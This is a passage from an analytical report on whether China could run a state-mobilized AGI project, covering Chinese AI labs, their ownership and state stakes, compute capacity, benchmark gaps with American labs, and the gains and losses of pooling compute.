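Later statements give no sign that the leadership has moved closer to such a task. Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 by asking how people should get along with "thinking machines" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). His four proposals covered open development, safety, cultural diversity and international governance, and none concerned AGI. He called for AI to be a "trusted tool" always under human control, and credited China's progress to the interplay of an efficient market and a well-functioning government.

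Xi's speech is weak evidence about a strategic program because he was addressing foreign guests and inviting their countries to join a new AI cooperation organization in Shanghai. Announcing a race for AGI would have made them less likely to join. His demand for human control officially rules out some ways of building AGI, but not AGI itself.

Statements for a domestic audience are more useful, and they point toward applications. In Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), published on 1 December, Wang Ruomeng of the planning agency promised key projects under AI Plus, with priority for mining, work at heights and emergency response. China has more than 30 national bases where companies can test AI in industries such as energy and health care. The agency put the penetration rate of AI in key industries above 80 percent, although Xinhua did not explain how the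 rate was calculated.

Zhu Keli, an economist quoted in the same article, said that China's AI progress had centered on competition between large models and on demonstrations, and that the years to 2030 were the time for large-scale use. He warned against putting concepts ahead of practical results. His remarks are not policy, but an official news agency would be unlikely to feature them if the leadership were preparing the public for a national AGI campaign.

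Beijing might be preparing a national AGI project without telling the public. The Central Science and Technology Commission keeps its working groups secret, and Huawei and the government concealed the Shenzhen lithography project for years. Official texts therefore can't rule out a hidden AGI project. They show only that Beijing has not publicly instructed ministries and provinces to contribute to one, as it normally would for a national task.

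A hidden AGI project would also be harder to supply than the lithography one. The engineers in Shenzhen could buy old machines and recruit retired specialists from abroad. An AGI project would need people who had already trained frontier models, and tens of thousands of advanced chips when Chinese companies were competing for every one they could get. Most people with that experience work for private companies, whose customers and competitors would probably notice if chips and senior researchers began to disappear.

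## Who builds frontier AI in China

Companies build China's best AI models, and founders control most of the newer companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) fund AI research from their large internet businesses. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun are newer and rely mainly on money from founders and investors. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese corporate filings, traced who owned these five newer companies as of August 2026.

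### The leading developers

| Developer | Who controls it | Main models in 2026 | Where its shares trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Hangzhou | Founder Liang Wenfeng | V4 Pro, V4.1 Flash | Unlisted |
| Moonshot AI, Beijing | Founder Yang Zhilin | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Unlisted |
| Zhipu, Beijing | Eight shareholders who act together | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | Hong Kong |
| MiniMax, Shanghai | Founder Yan Junjie, through extra votes | M3 | Hong Kong |
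| StepFun, Shanghai | Unclear since a restructuring in April 2026 | Step series | Unlisted |
| Alibaba, Hangzhou | A partnership of senior executives, which nominates most directors | Qwen3.7-Max | New York and Hong Kong |
| Tencent, Shenzhen | Its managers; the largest shareholder is the Dutch investor Prosus | Hunyuan series | Hong Kong |
| ByteDance, Beijing | Founder Zhang Yiming | Doubao series | Unlisted |

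Baidu and Huawei also make large models, and companies from other industries keep joining, including the phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the games company miHoYo. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares this to Apple, DoorDash and Epic Games all deciding to train their own models. Xiaomi already has a model with more than a trillion parameters, according to *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026).

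Some of these companies are more open about wanting AGI than the government is. Liang repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he was committed to AGI, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* in the *South China Morning Post* (Jiang, 2026). A month earlier, Kyle Chan told a US House committee that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026).

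State media still treat the companies' models as national achievements. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and anyone can download it. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the Party-run *Global Times*, called the model a member of the "China team".

### How far they trail the American labs

In late October 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, the highest of any open-weight model, meaning one whose weights others can download. Moonshot had not yet released the weights but had promised to do so shortly. Anthropic and OpenAI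 both released stronger models in November.

Other Chinese models scored much lower. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash each had 32 points, fewer than Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5, according to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. V4.1 Flash did better on one demanding part of the index, which grades a model's changes to real software by whether the project's maintainers would accept them, scoring 28 percent, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon.

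On the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model was only 3 points behind the leader, compared with 12 in October. The new version relies more on private questions and long practical tasks. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which may partly explain why the earlier gap was so small.

This is a reason to be careful with reports that China has caught up. In April, Caixin (2026) summarized a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percent. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited a ranking that placed Kimi K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship the month before.

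Estimates in months are easier to understand, though less exact than they look. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a shorter estimate from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, points out that labs release models weeks or months apart, so the estimated gap depends partly on which two releases are compared.

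A lag of four to eight months fits most of this evidence, and the October results favor the upper half of that range. These estimates cover only public models, so they miss any better ones that labs have not released. The ranking of the Chinese firms is less stable than the lag. In June, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) ranked Zhipu first and Moonshot's model at the time behind those of MiniMax and DeepSeek, but by October Moonshot was ahead of them all.

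Part of the Chinese firms' progress may depend on the American labs. The *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) from the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee accuses major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and train their own on them, a practice called distillation. If distillation contributed as much as the report contends, Chinese firms would find it harder to overtake the American labs than to follow them.

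The report has a political purpose. The committees' two Republican chairmen wrote it, and they want American companies to use fewer Chinese models and Washington to support American open-weight ones. They compare the Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent billions of dollars replacing. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) notes that the chairmen relied partly on classified briefings, which outsiders can't check.

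### Where the researchers trained

The leading figures in Chinese AI come from a few institutions. WireScreen used a February 2025 list of 52 of them, including executives, professors and officials. Four in five have doctorates, and 16 have worked at Microsoft, most of them at its Beijing research laboratory, which opened in 1998. StepFun's chief executive, Jiang Daxin, worked there, as did the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot studied at Tsinghua University and then at Carnegie Mellon in the United States.

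Below the top ranks, more researchers have studied and worked only in China. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of more than 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. DeepSeek may not be typical, since it was known for hiring recent Chinese graduates. The bomb program depended far more on foreign-trained leaders than DeepSeek does.

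There is no public count of how many of these researchers came from state institutes. Counting them would also be difficult, because China's leading universities belong to the state and nearly all of the researchers studied or worked at one. The clearest link is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-controlled nonprofit. In 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of Zhipu, led the project, and Yang worked on it before he started Moonshot. The academy gave some future founders early practice with large models, but they built their best models at companies.

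Researchers also move often between firms. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, describes companies such as ByteDance and Tencent recruiting rivals' researchers with offers worth millions, and notes that the industry's main cities are all within a two-hour flight of one another. Some researchers come from abroad. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, came from OpenAI, and ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google to lead its basic AI research. Executives move too. Yin Qi, who had run the facial-recognition company Megvii, became StepFun's chairman in January 2026.

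### Revenue and investors

The start-ups earn little relative to their valuations. Zhipu had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 at a value of about $7 billion, and by mid-July its market value had reached $65 billion, roughly 600 times its 2025 revenue. MiniMax listed a day after Zhipu and raised another HK$16 billion (about $2 billion) in July.

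Price wars are one reason revenue is low. Lin writes that ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent in May 2024, and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut theirs within days. Two years later, DeepSeek permanently reduced the price of V4 Pro by 75 percent. A company with a profitable internet business can survive these cuts longer than one that sells only AI.

The start-ups' investors include their competitors. Tencent has invested in all five, and Alibaba in three. Alibaba is also MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, with 12.6 percent, although the two companies sell models to the same kinds of customers.

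DeepSeek had no outside investors until June 2026. Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, initially funded the laboratory with about $420 million. In the autumn DeepSeek raised far more. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, which draws on registration records from November, puts the company's value at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) after its second round. The new investors hold 17.3 percent through one partnership, a stake worth about 106 billion yuan at that valuation. DeepSeek has not disclosed how much it raised, but earlier press reports put the amount at about 105.5 billion yuan. The round is the largest venture financing any Chinese AI company has obtained.

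### The state's stakes

The House chairmen wrote that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help the leading Chinese developers withstand heavy losses. Other sources confirm that the state has invested in most of the start-ups, but all the measurable stakes are minority stakes.

**Zhipu** has the best-documented state shareholders. According to its listing prospectus, government bodies own 4.9 percent and Tsinghua University owns 3.5 percent. Press reports say the money came from competing cities. Shen's *Chinese AI unicorn Zhipu adds Beijing, Shenzhen government funds as shareholders* reports that funds belonging to those two cities bought shares. The Standard's *US blacklisted Zhipu AI gets fresh funding from Chinese state firm* reports investments by a state conglomerate from Zhuhai and a Hangzhou city fund. Hangzhou's officials were therefore backing a Beijing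 rival of DeepSeek, their own city's best-known AI company. Shanghai's state investors added 1 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025).

WireScreen found that 18 government bodies indirectly hold a combined 18.1 percent of **Moonshot**'s Beijing company. None of the company's 13 direct shareholders is a government body, but WireScreen traced the investment funds among them back to their owners. The national pension fund accounts for 7.4 points of the total and may only want a good return. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026), an article in the state-run *China Daily*, supports the general finding but not the percentage. It lists a Beijing government AI fund, a Shanghai state fund and the state telecom company China Mobile as new investors. The 18.1 percent covers only the Chinese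 operating company. Foreign venture capital usually enters such groups through a holding company abroad, which Chinese filings leave out.

**DeepSeek** sold the state only a small stake in its first funding round. In May the press reported that the state chip fund was in talks to lead the round, but WireScreen found only a 0.28 percent state stake, held by a national AI fund. This appears to be the fund that Zhang (2025) described as having 60.06 billion yuan, nearly all from the third phase of the chip fund. The AI fund was reportedly the only outside investor with voting shares.

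The second round brought in larger state companies. China Mobile supplied about 7.7 percent of the money, which works out to roughly 1.3 percent of DeepSeek, and a unit of the state-controlled broker Citic Securities supplied about as much. China Telecom also invested. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* independently reports that powerful state-backed institutions joined. Liang held 81.6 percent in August, so he now has about two-thirds unless he bought or sold shares in the round. DeepSeek has not said whether the latest investors can vote.

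**StepFun** is harder to assess. Shanghai state investment companies and the state insurer China Life joined its January 2026 funding round, which Fortune (2026) reports at $717 million, but no shareholder list since its restructuring shows how much they own. Fortune also reports that state-backed capital anchors some of the industry's biggest financings.

WireScreen's figures show no government stake in MiniMax. Of the large internet companies, ByteDance has a small state-backed shareholder in one of its main Chinese subsidiaries, which has owned 1 percent since 2021 and has a seat on that subsidiary's board.

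Fortune describes such financings as bets by government entities on chosen national champions. That description fits StepFun better than DeepSeek, which became well known before the state bought a stake in it. Many local funds also put their own city's interests first, as they did with chip plants.

### Who owns the compute

The large internet companies own much of the computing power available for frontier models. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. ByteDance and Tencent also run big clusters, and Huawei builds data centers around its own chips. DeepSeek began with a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips that High-Flyer had assembled. Most of the other start-ups rent much of their computing power, sometimes from cloud companies that also compete with them.

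State telecom companies are the main government-owned suppliers. China Mobile has a nationwide cloud business. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told *China Daily* that China Mobile's investment in Moonshot could give it more stable access to computing. If so, China Mobile could matter more to Moonshot as a supplier than as a small shareholder.

Even the biggest Chinese data centers are small by American standards. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the world's largest. A training run that took all of Colossus 2 ninety days would take Horinger about three and a half years. Chinese firms can combine several sites, but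 moving data between distant ones slows training.

Liang gave investors a similar figure for the whole country in May, according to the Jamestown Foundation. He said China had only 5 percent of the computing power of the United States, which put it two years behind. He was raising money to buy more, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. Epoch AI had no such reason, but its estimate compares only two sites. Together, the estimates suggest that the United States has more than ten times China's computing power at the largest sites and perhaps nationally. The two countries' models are much closer in capability, so Chinese developers have been using their chips efficiently, learning from American models, or both.

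Chinese firms also use computers outside China. The *Financial Times* reported in late 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers with Nvidia chips. An estimate of computing power inside China therefore understates what the biggest companies can use.

### The state institutes

Four state-backed institutes do the best-known government work on general AI. Comparable figures for their budgets and staff are scarce, and head counts would be misleading because many of their researchers also hold university posts.

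| Institute | Leader | Notable work |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Wang Zhongyuan, formerly of Microsoft | Wu Dao 2.0; Emu3, a model for text, images and video |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Zhou Bowen | InternLM language models; Intern-S1, a model for science |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | Gao Wen, its founding director | PanGu-α, a language model built with Huawei in 2021 |
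| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | Zhu Songchun | Tong Tong, a simulated child that acts in a virtual home |

The institutes do useful research, but companies made all the Chinese models that Artificial Analysis put among the open-weight leaders in June and October. The Shanghai laboratory built Intern-S1, released in 2025, on an Alibaba language model. Peng Cheng trained PanGu-α on 2,048 Huawei chips, which was a large number for an institute in 2021 but only a fifth of the number in High-Flyer's cluster.

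### How private the labs are

Founders, internet companies and the state all have money in the same start-ups, so WireScreen argues that classifying them as private or state-owned is too crude. The distinction is more useful for control, because filings show fairly clearly who controls most of them. Liang and Yang own majorities of their companies' Chinese businesses. Yan had 72 percent of the votes at MiniMax when it listed, although his holding companies now have less than a quarter of the shares.

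DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are private by the ordinary test of who chooses the chief executive and decides what to build. Zhipu is also private, but it came out of a state university and has raised money from at least five city governments or their companies. StepFun may prove to be the exception once its new shareholder list is public.

"Founder-controlled" describes the three start-ups more exactly than "private", which can suggest that the state has no money in them. The state's share is also growing. DeepSeek had no outside shareholders at the start of 2026, but by November its shareholders included two state telecom companies, a unit of a state-controlled broker and a national AI fund.

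## Whether AGI is the kind of task that mobilization suits

DeepSeek's state shareholders can bring it money and perhaps chips, but they can't make its research easier to plan. Whether a task suits a national campaign doesn't depend on who owns the organizations doing it. Four of the seven conditions behind the bomb program's success concern the task itself: other countries had shown that the goal was possible, a clear test would show whether China had reached it, managers could divide up and assign the work, and a few working devices were enough.

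### What American progress proves

After the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, every government, including China's, knew that an atomic bomb could work. No lab has publicly demonstrated AGI, so a Chinese AGI program would start without that assurance.

Researchers in a Chinese AGI effort would still tend to know that the next level of ability is within reach, because American labs usually release a model some months before Chinese labs match it. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The company kept its method secret, but competitors now knew that such a method could work. DeepSeek released a comparable model about four months later.

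Each release shows only that the next step is possible. In January 2025 Li relayed the opinion of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, that large language models would not lead to AGI. Li suspected that the gains from making models larger might have reached a ceiling, though he acknowledged that they could continue for some years. If current methods cannot reach AGI, a country that copies the Americans step by step will not reach it either.

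Present methods have not hit a visible ceiling so far. The best score on the capabilities index in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. This makes it more likely that present methods will go a long way, but it can't show that they lead to AGI. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible on about 20 watts, and some researchers treat it as the missing proof, but a natural example doesn't show that engineers can reproduce it. Nuclear fusion powers the sun, for example, yet nobody has sold electricity from a fusion plant.

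American progress can show a country content to follow that AGI is possible, as Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb would work, but it can't do this for a country that wants to be first. China tested its first atomic bomb 19 years after the United States did and still got the security it wanted. An AGI program on the same model would have to assume that coming second is good enough.

### The comparison with nuclear energy and solar cells

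The bomb program also started with science that was already mature. Fang, Li and colleagues (2020) compared AI with nuclear energy and solar cells in *Research on Innovation Path of Artificial Intelligence Technology Based on Comparative Analysis* to work out how China should develop AI under a whole-nation system.

| | Nuclear energy | Solar cells | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic theory | Complete, with the chain reaction understood by 1939 | Complete, starting from a discovery in 1839 | Thin, with many methods for particular problems |
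| Technology | Mature | Good but uneven, because new materials lag | Good for ordinary uses, weak at the high end |
| First uses | Military, then a Soviet power station in 1954 | A US satellite in 1958, then a commercial one in 1962 | Civilian |

The row on theory matters most for mobilization. In 1955, physicists could estimate how much uranium a bomb needed before China had enriched any. AI developers can predict some statistics of a larger model, but they usually have to build it to learn what it can do. Li compares the unexplained success of large models to the puzzles that led to relativity and quantum mechanics. If he is right, AI today is about where physics was around 1900, half a century before China began work on its bomb.

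Fang and colleagues wanted a new research body, backed by the State Council and the Central Military Commission, in which scientists would explore basic theory freely and concentrated teams would tackle advanced technology. They also argued that civilian demand could not bring AI to human-level ability, because companies earned enough from narrow uses such as speech and image recognition. In their view, military demand would have to drive development, because armies need systems that can cope with missing information and a determined opponent.

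That prediction has proved wrong, since companies with civilian customers have built far more general models in both China and the United States. The history behind it is also selective. Fang and colleagues cite Japanese robots and IBM's chess computer as evidence that AI's uses began in civilian markets, but they leave out the American defense money that paid for much early AI research. Their account of solar cells stops before Chinese manufacturers, many of them private, made the cells cheap by competing for customers, which is the part of that history that most resembles AI. Their point about thin theory still holds, because planners can't schedule a discovery the way they can schedule the construction of a factory.

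### A test for AGI

American analysts could confirm China's first bomb from its debris. Similar evidence for AGI is hard to imagine. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues found that AGI had no agreed definition, no precedents and no measures of progress. Proposed tests include passing for human in conversation, making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and earning a university degree. Li thinks models have already passed the conversation test in some fields, but that did not settle whether AGI had arrived.

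Li also lists several possible meanings of "general". A general AI might solve every problem that people can solve, solve every problem that some mathematical model can describe, or merely attempt any problem it can perceive. He expects AGI to come gradually and advises his colleagues not to worry about the date.

AI developers can measure progress toward AGI well, but there is no agreed score that would count as reaching it. During training, a lab can check continually how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so it often learns within days that a run is going wrong. Epoch AI's index makes the 2022 complaint about measuring progress look out of date.

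The lack of an agreed definition of AGI would make a commission's work harder. The Central Special Commission could hold factories to the goal of a nuclear test in 1964 because everyone knew what a successful test was. Officials told to deliver AGI by 2030 could pick an easy definition, and developers could train their models on the test questions. Their superiors would then receive exaggerated reports of success, as China's leaders did about steel production in 1958.

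Beijing could avoid this by setting a narrower target, such as beating the best American model on private tests that an outside organization runs. This target would be hard to fake, and a commission could enforce it. But it would measure whether China had caught up, and American labs would keep raising the standard, whereas the physical requirements for a nuclear explosion stayed the same while China worked on the bomb.

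### What a ministry can assign

Much of what an AGI effort needs is ordinary construction and manufacturing. Epoch AI finds that around two years is enough for a company to build a data center that uses a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A ministry can tell a grid company to connect it and a state telecom company to run it. Chips are harder to make, but the government can divide that work among companies and institutes too, as it has in the Shenzhen lithography project.

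Officials are planning along these lines. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported in June that agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on linked computing hubs. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state firms would operate most of them. The Standard added that domestic suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, and that the plan was still in early discussions.

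China's $295 billion AI buildout comes to about $59 billion a year, while the large American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026 alone. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) calls the sum "peanuts" and points out that officials gave the same figure in January 2025.

Mobilization is less suited to developing research ideas. Alvin Wang Graylin, in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), describes the shortage of compute as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", because Chinese labs have reorganized their work around it. The labs made those changes themselves. CSET suggests that Chinese organizations might reach AGI by other routes, through better algorithms or a different type of system that uses large models as only one part. To assign that work, the government would have to choose a route before anyone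 knew which one would work.

The bomb program also needed original ideas. The leadership got them by giving Yu Min's hydrogen bomb group a clear question, a computer and a few months together, and an AI program could treat its researchers the same way. But the bomb needed only a few such ideas and then years of engineering, while AI labs need new ideas for each generation of models and have to test them in experiments that use scarce chips. Assigning the construction work would let researchers run more experiments, but someone would still have to decide which ones to run.

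### What pooling compute would gain

The simplest thing a national project could do is combine the labs' chips. Suppose that the compute used for the largest training runs grows g-fold each year, and that n labs own clusters of equal size. A merged cluster would be n times as large as each lab's was. A single lab would have reached that size by itself after t years, where g<sup>t</sup> = n, so the merger gains

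t = ln n / ln g years.

If five labs merge and training compute grows fivefold a year, the merged project gains exactly one year. Epoch AI's November 2026 update estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown at that rate since 2020. The project gains the year only once, because afterward its compute grows no faster than before and there are no more labs to merge.

Berg and Ho (2025) reached a similar result for the United States in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* They estimated that combining American compute would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise have, bringing training runs of a given size forward by about a year. If the government also spent the same share of national income as it did on the Apollo program at its peak, the gain would be about two years.

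Slower growth makes a merger more valuable, because a single lab would take longer to reach the same size.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Reason to consider it | Gain from merging five equal clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | The trend since 2020 | 12 months |
| 3.6 times | Training runs stop getting longer | 15 months |
| 2.5 times | Training compute grows only as fast as sales of AI computing power | 21 months |

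The middle case could arrive soon. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, and annual growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but Chinese labs can't freely buy the best ones. The case for pooling is therefore stronger in China than in the United States.

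Even so, pooling would not close the gap between the two countries. If Huawei's site at Horinger has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American data center, five such sites would have 35 percent. If capacity grows fivefold a year, the remaining difference equals about eight months of growth. American labs could also respond by merging. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the reverse case, in which a merged Western project prompts China to centralize.

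A year of compute growth is also not the same as a year of progress. Berg and Ho note that labs run a series of smaller experiments before a big run to make sure it will work. Each experiment depends on the last, so extra chips can't shorten the series much.

### Losses from distance and mixed chips

The formula assumes that merged clusters work like one machine. Chinese clusters are in different cities and use different chips, and both differences waste computing power when the clusters are merged.

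Chips in a training run exchange results constantly. Li writes that developers therefore keep large runs on a campus one or two kilometers across, where delays are at most a few milliseconds. He doubts that many small data centers far apart could train a very large model together without a change in the training method.

In a small Chinese experiment, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025, *GeoPipe*) split a model's layers among 64 Huawei chips at three sites connected by 120-kilometer links. Light takes about 0.6 milliseconds to travel that far through fiber, and a narrow link adds more delay. Each site must wait for another site's results before it can continue, and one wait causes the next. To keep the chips busy, Dai and colleagues had the sites start extra batches of data early. This reduced the share of time the chips sat idle by up to 79 percent and the time for each training step by about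 9 percent. The method requires more memory to hold unfinished batches, and a frontier run would use hundreds of times as many chips.

Google DeepMind has been working on the kind of change Li had in mind. In its method, each cluster trains its own copy of the model on its own data. After a set number of steps, the clusters send only the changes in their weights to a central program, which averages the changes and sends back an updated model. If the clusters do this every hundred steps instead of every step, they exchange a hundredth as much data.

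*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes the latest version, in which the central program doesn't wait for slow or broken clusters. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over ordinary internet links, and the model was as good as one trained in a single data center.

The method also limits the damage when chips fail. If each chip breaks down once a year on average, a run on 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. In Google's simulation, a single cluster of that size spent 40 percent of its time on useful work even when it could reorganize itself around failures, compared with 86 percent for sixteen loosely connected clusters with the same total number of chips. The researchers had only thousands of real chips, and 12 billion parameters is far fewer than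 the 2.8 trillion of Moonshot's Kimi K3, so nobody has publicly shown that the method works at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a possible training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but predicts that developers will enlarge their single sites first. Distance no longer seems to be an absolute barrier, though companies seem likely to avoid spreading out while they can.

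Mixed chips cause other losses. Each manufacturer has its own software, its chips round numbers slightly differently, and a fast chip may have to wait for a slow one. At the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tang, Li and colleagues (*H2*, 2025) trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 1,024 chips of four types and compared the training speed with the combined speed of four separate clusters. The result depended on the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before it updates its weights. With the same batch size as a single cluster, the mixed system reached 77 percent of the combined speed. With a batch four times as large, it reached 104 percent.

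The larger figure exceeds 100 percent because Tang and colleagues gave the parts of the model that need the most memory to the chips that had the most. But a model trained with larger batches updates less often, and past a certain batch size it learns less from each piece of text. The true efficiency probably lies between the two results. *HetCCL* (2026) found a smaller loss of efficiency, with steps taking only 7.6 percent longer when another maker's server replaced one of two Nvidia servers, but that test used a small model.

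Even the worse result only slightly weakens the case for pooling. At 77 percent efficiency, five clusters do the work of 3.9, and the gain falls from twelve months to ten. If pooling wastes half the computing power, the gain is still seven months. Pooling five clusters is worse than leaving one lab with its own only if it wastes more than four-fifths of the total.

Officials have begun to pool compute. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes efforts led by the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory to bring companies and institutes together to train large models. The government is also building a national network to sell spare computing power, although Tom's Hardware reports that delays and incompatible hardware are hindering it. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, reads the 15th Five-Year Plan as an attempt to get more output from the chips China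 already has. According to Li, computing centers that mainly serve companies typically use only 10 to 15 percent of their capacity. But the spare capacity is scattered, so it may help small firms more than a frontier lab.

### One approach or five

Merging labs also reduces the number of ideas they try. Suppose five labs follow independent approaches, each with a 20 percent chance of reaching AGI by some date. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67 percent. A government that merges the labs and pursues a single approach has to raise that approach's chance from 20 percent to more than 67 percent to improve the overall odds, and a year's worth of extra compute might not do that.

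Chinese labs are not independent, however, because most of them train large language models, and they compete for the same chips and hire each other's researchers. Suppose they all rely on one assumption, such as that language models can lead to AGI. In each row below, every lab still has a 20 percent chance overall.

| Chance that the shared assumption is right | Each lab's chance if it is right | Chance that at least one of five succeeds |
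|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 40% | 46% |
| 25% | 80% | 25% |

The merged lab now has a lower figure to beat, but this may not help, because the lab may depend on the same assumption. In the 50 percent case, a merged lab that also bets on language models fails half the time whatever it does. To beat 46 percent overall, it would have to succeed more than 92 percent of the time when the assumption is right.

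The answer changes if the shared risk is a shortage of chips. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AGI requires more compute than any one lab has, but not more than all five have together. The separate labs' chance of success is again 46 percent, but a merged lab would have enough compute, so merging is better if the merged lab's chance of success is above 46 percent. Correlation therefore favors a merger when the labs would all fail for lack of compute, but not when they would all fail because they had the same wrong idea.

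The second danger is a reason to fund unusual research. In the 50 percent case, a sixth language-model lab like the others would raise the chance of at least one success by less than 2 percentage points, while an unrelated approach with only a 5 percent chance of success would raise it by almost 3. Hannas and colleagues list five possible routes to general AI, including copying the structure of the brain, simulating evolution and linking brains to computers. By this reasoning, state funding for brain-inspired AI makes sense even if most such projects fail.

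These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Forethought's researchers are similarly uncertain about Western projects. They think pooled compute would speed up a single project but bureaucracy and reduced innovation would slow it down, and they can't tell which effect is larger.

A government could also pool its chips but keep several teams. The Manhattan Project pursued uranium and plutonium at the same time, and China planned to do the same until the Soviet withdrawal forced it to choose. Officials could let AI teams compete in small experiments on a shared cluster, then give most of the cluster to the best design for the final training run. This resembles the "horse racing" that Chinese research managers already use, and it would keep much of the variety of separate teams while gaining much of the compute of a single project. But it would need judges who could tell a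 promising design from a failing one early.

### One model and many copies

China needed only a few bombs, so it didn't have to mass-produce them. A trained model seems to suit mobilization even better in this respect, because it is a file that anyone with access can copy at almost no cost. Chinese semiconductor factories failed at mass production in the 1970s, but an AI lab would need to produce only one good model.

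Each copy still needs chips to run on. If the cluster of 10,000 chips from the earlier training example runs a finished model at 10 percent of the chips' theoretical speed, it performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time needs about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations for each token (a word or part of a word), so the cluster would produce 5 million tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second per copy, it could run 100,000 copies. An actual AGI might need far more computing power per copy, or less.

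Whether a few units are enough depends on what Beijing wants AGI for. A hundred thousand tireless experts would greatly help a weapons program or an AI lab but make little difference to an economy with more than 700 million workers. Most of the world's AI compute is already outside the leading labs, according to Epoch AI. A military or research advantage might require one model and a few large data centers, while meeting the AI Plus policy's adoption targets requires compute throughout the country.

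Even for military purposes, AGI differs from the bomb because its value depends more on what the other side has. A dozen deliverable warheads could deter an enemy that had thousands, because no government wanted to lose even one city. AI copies that design weapons, break into computer networks or do research would compete directly with the other side's copies. If the United States could run ten times as many, or better ones, the Chinese copies would lose much of their strategic value, although they could still do useful work at home.

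## Whether private firms and their researchers can be mobilized

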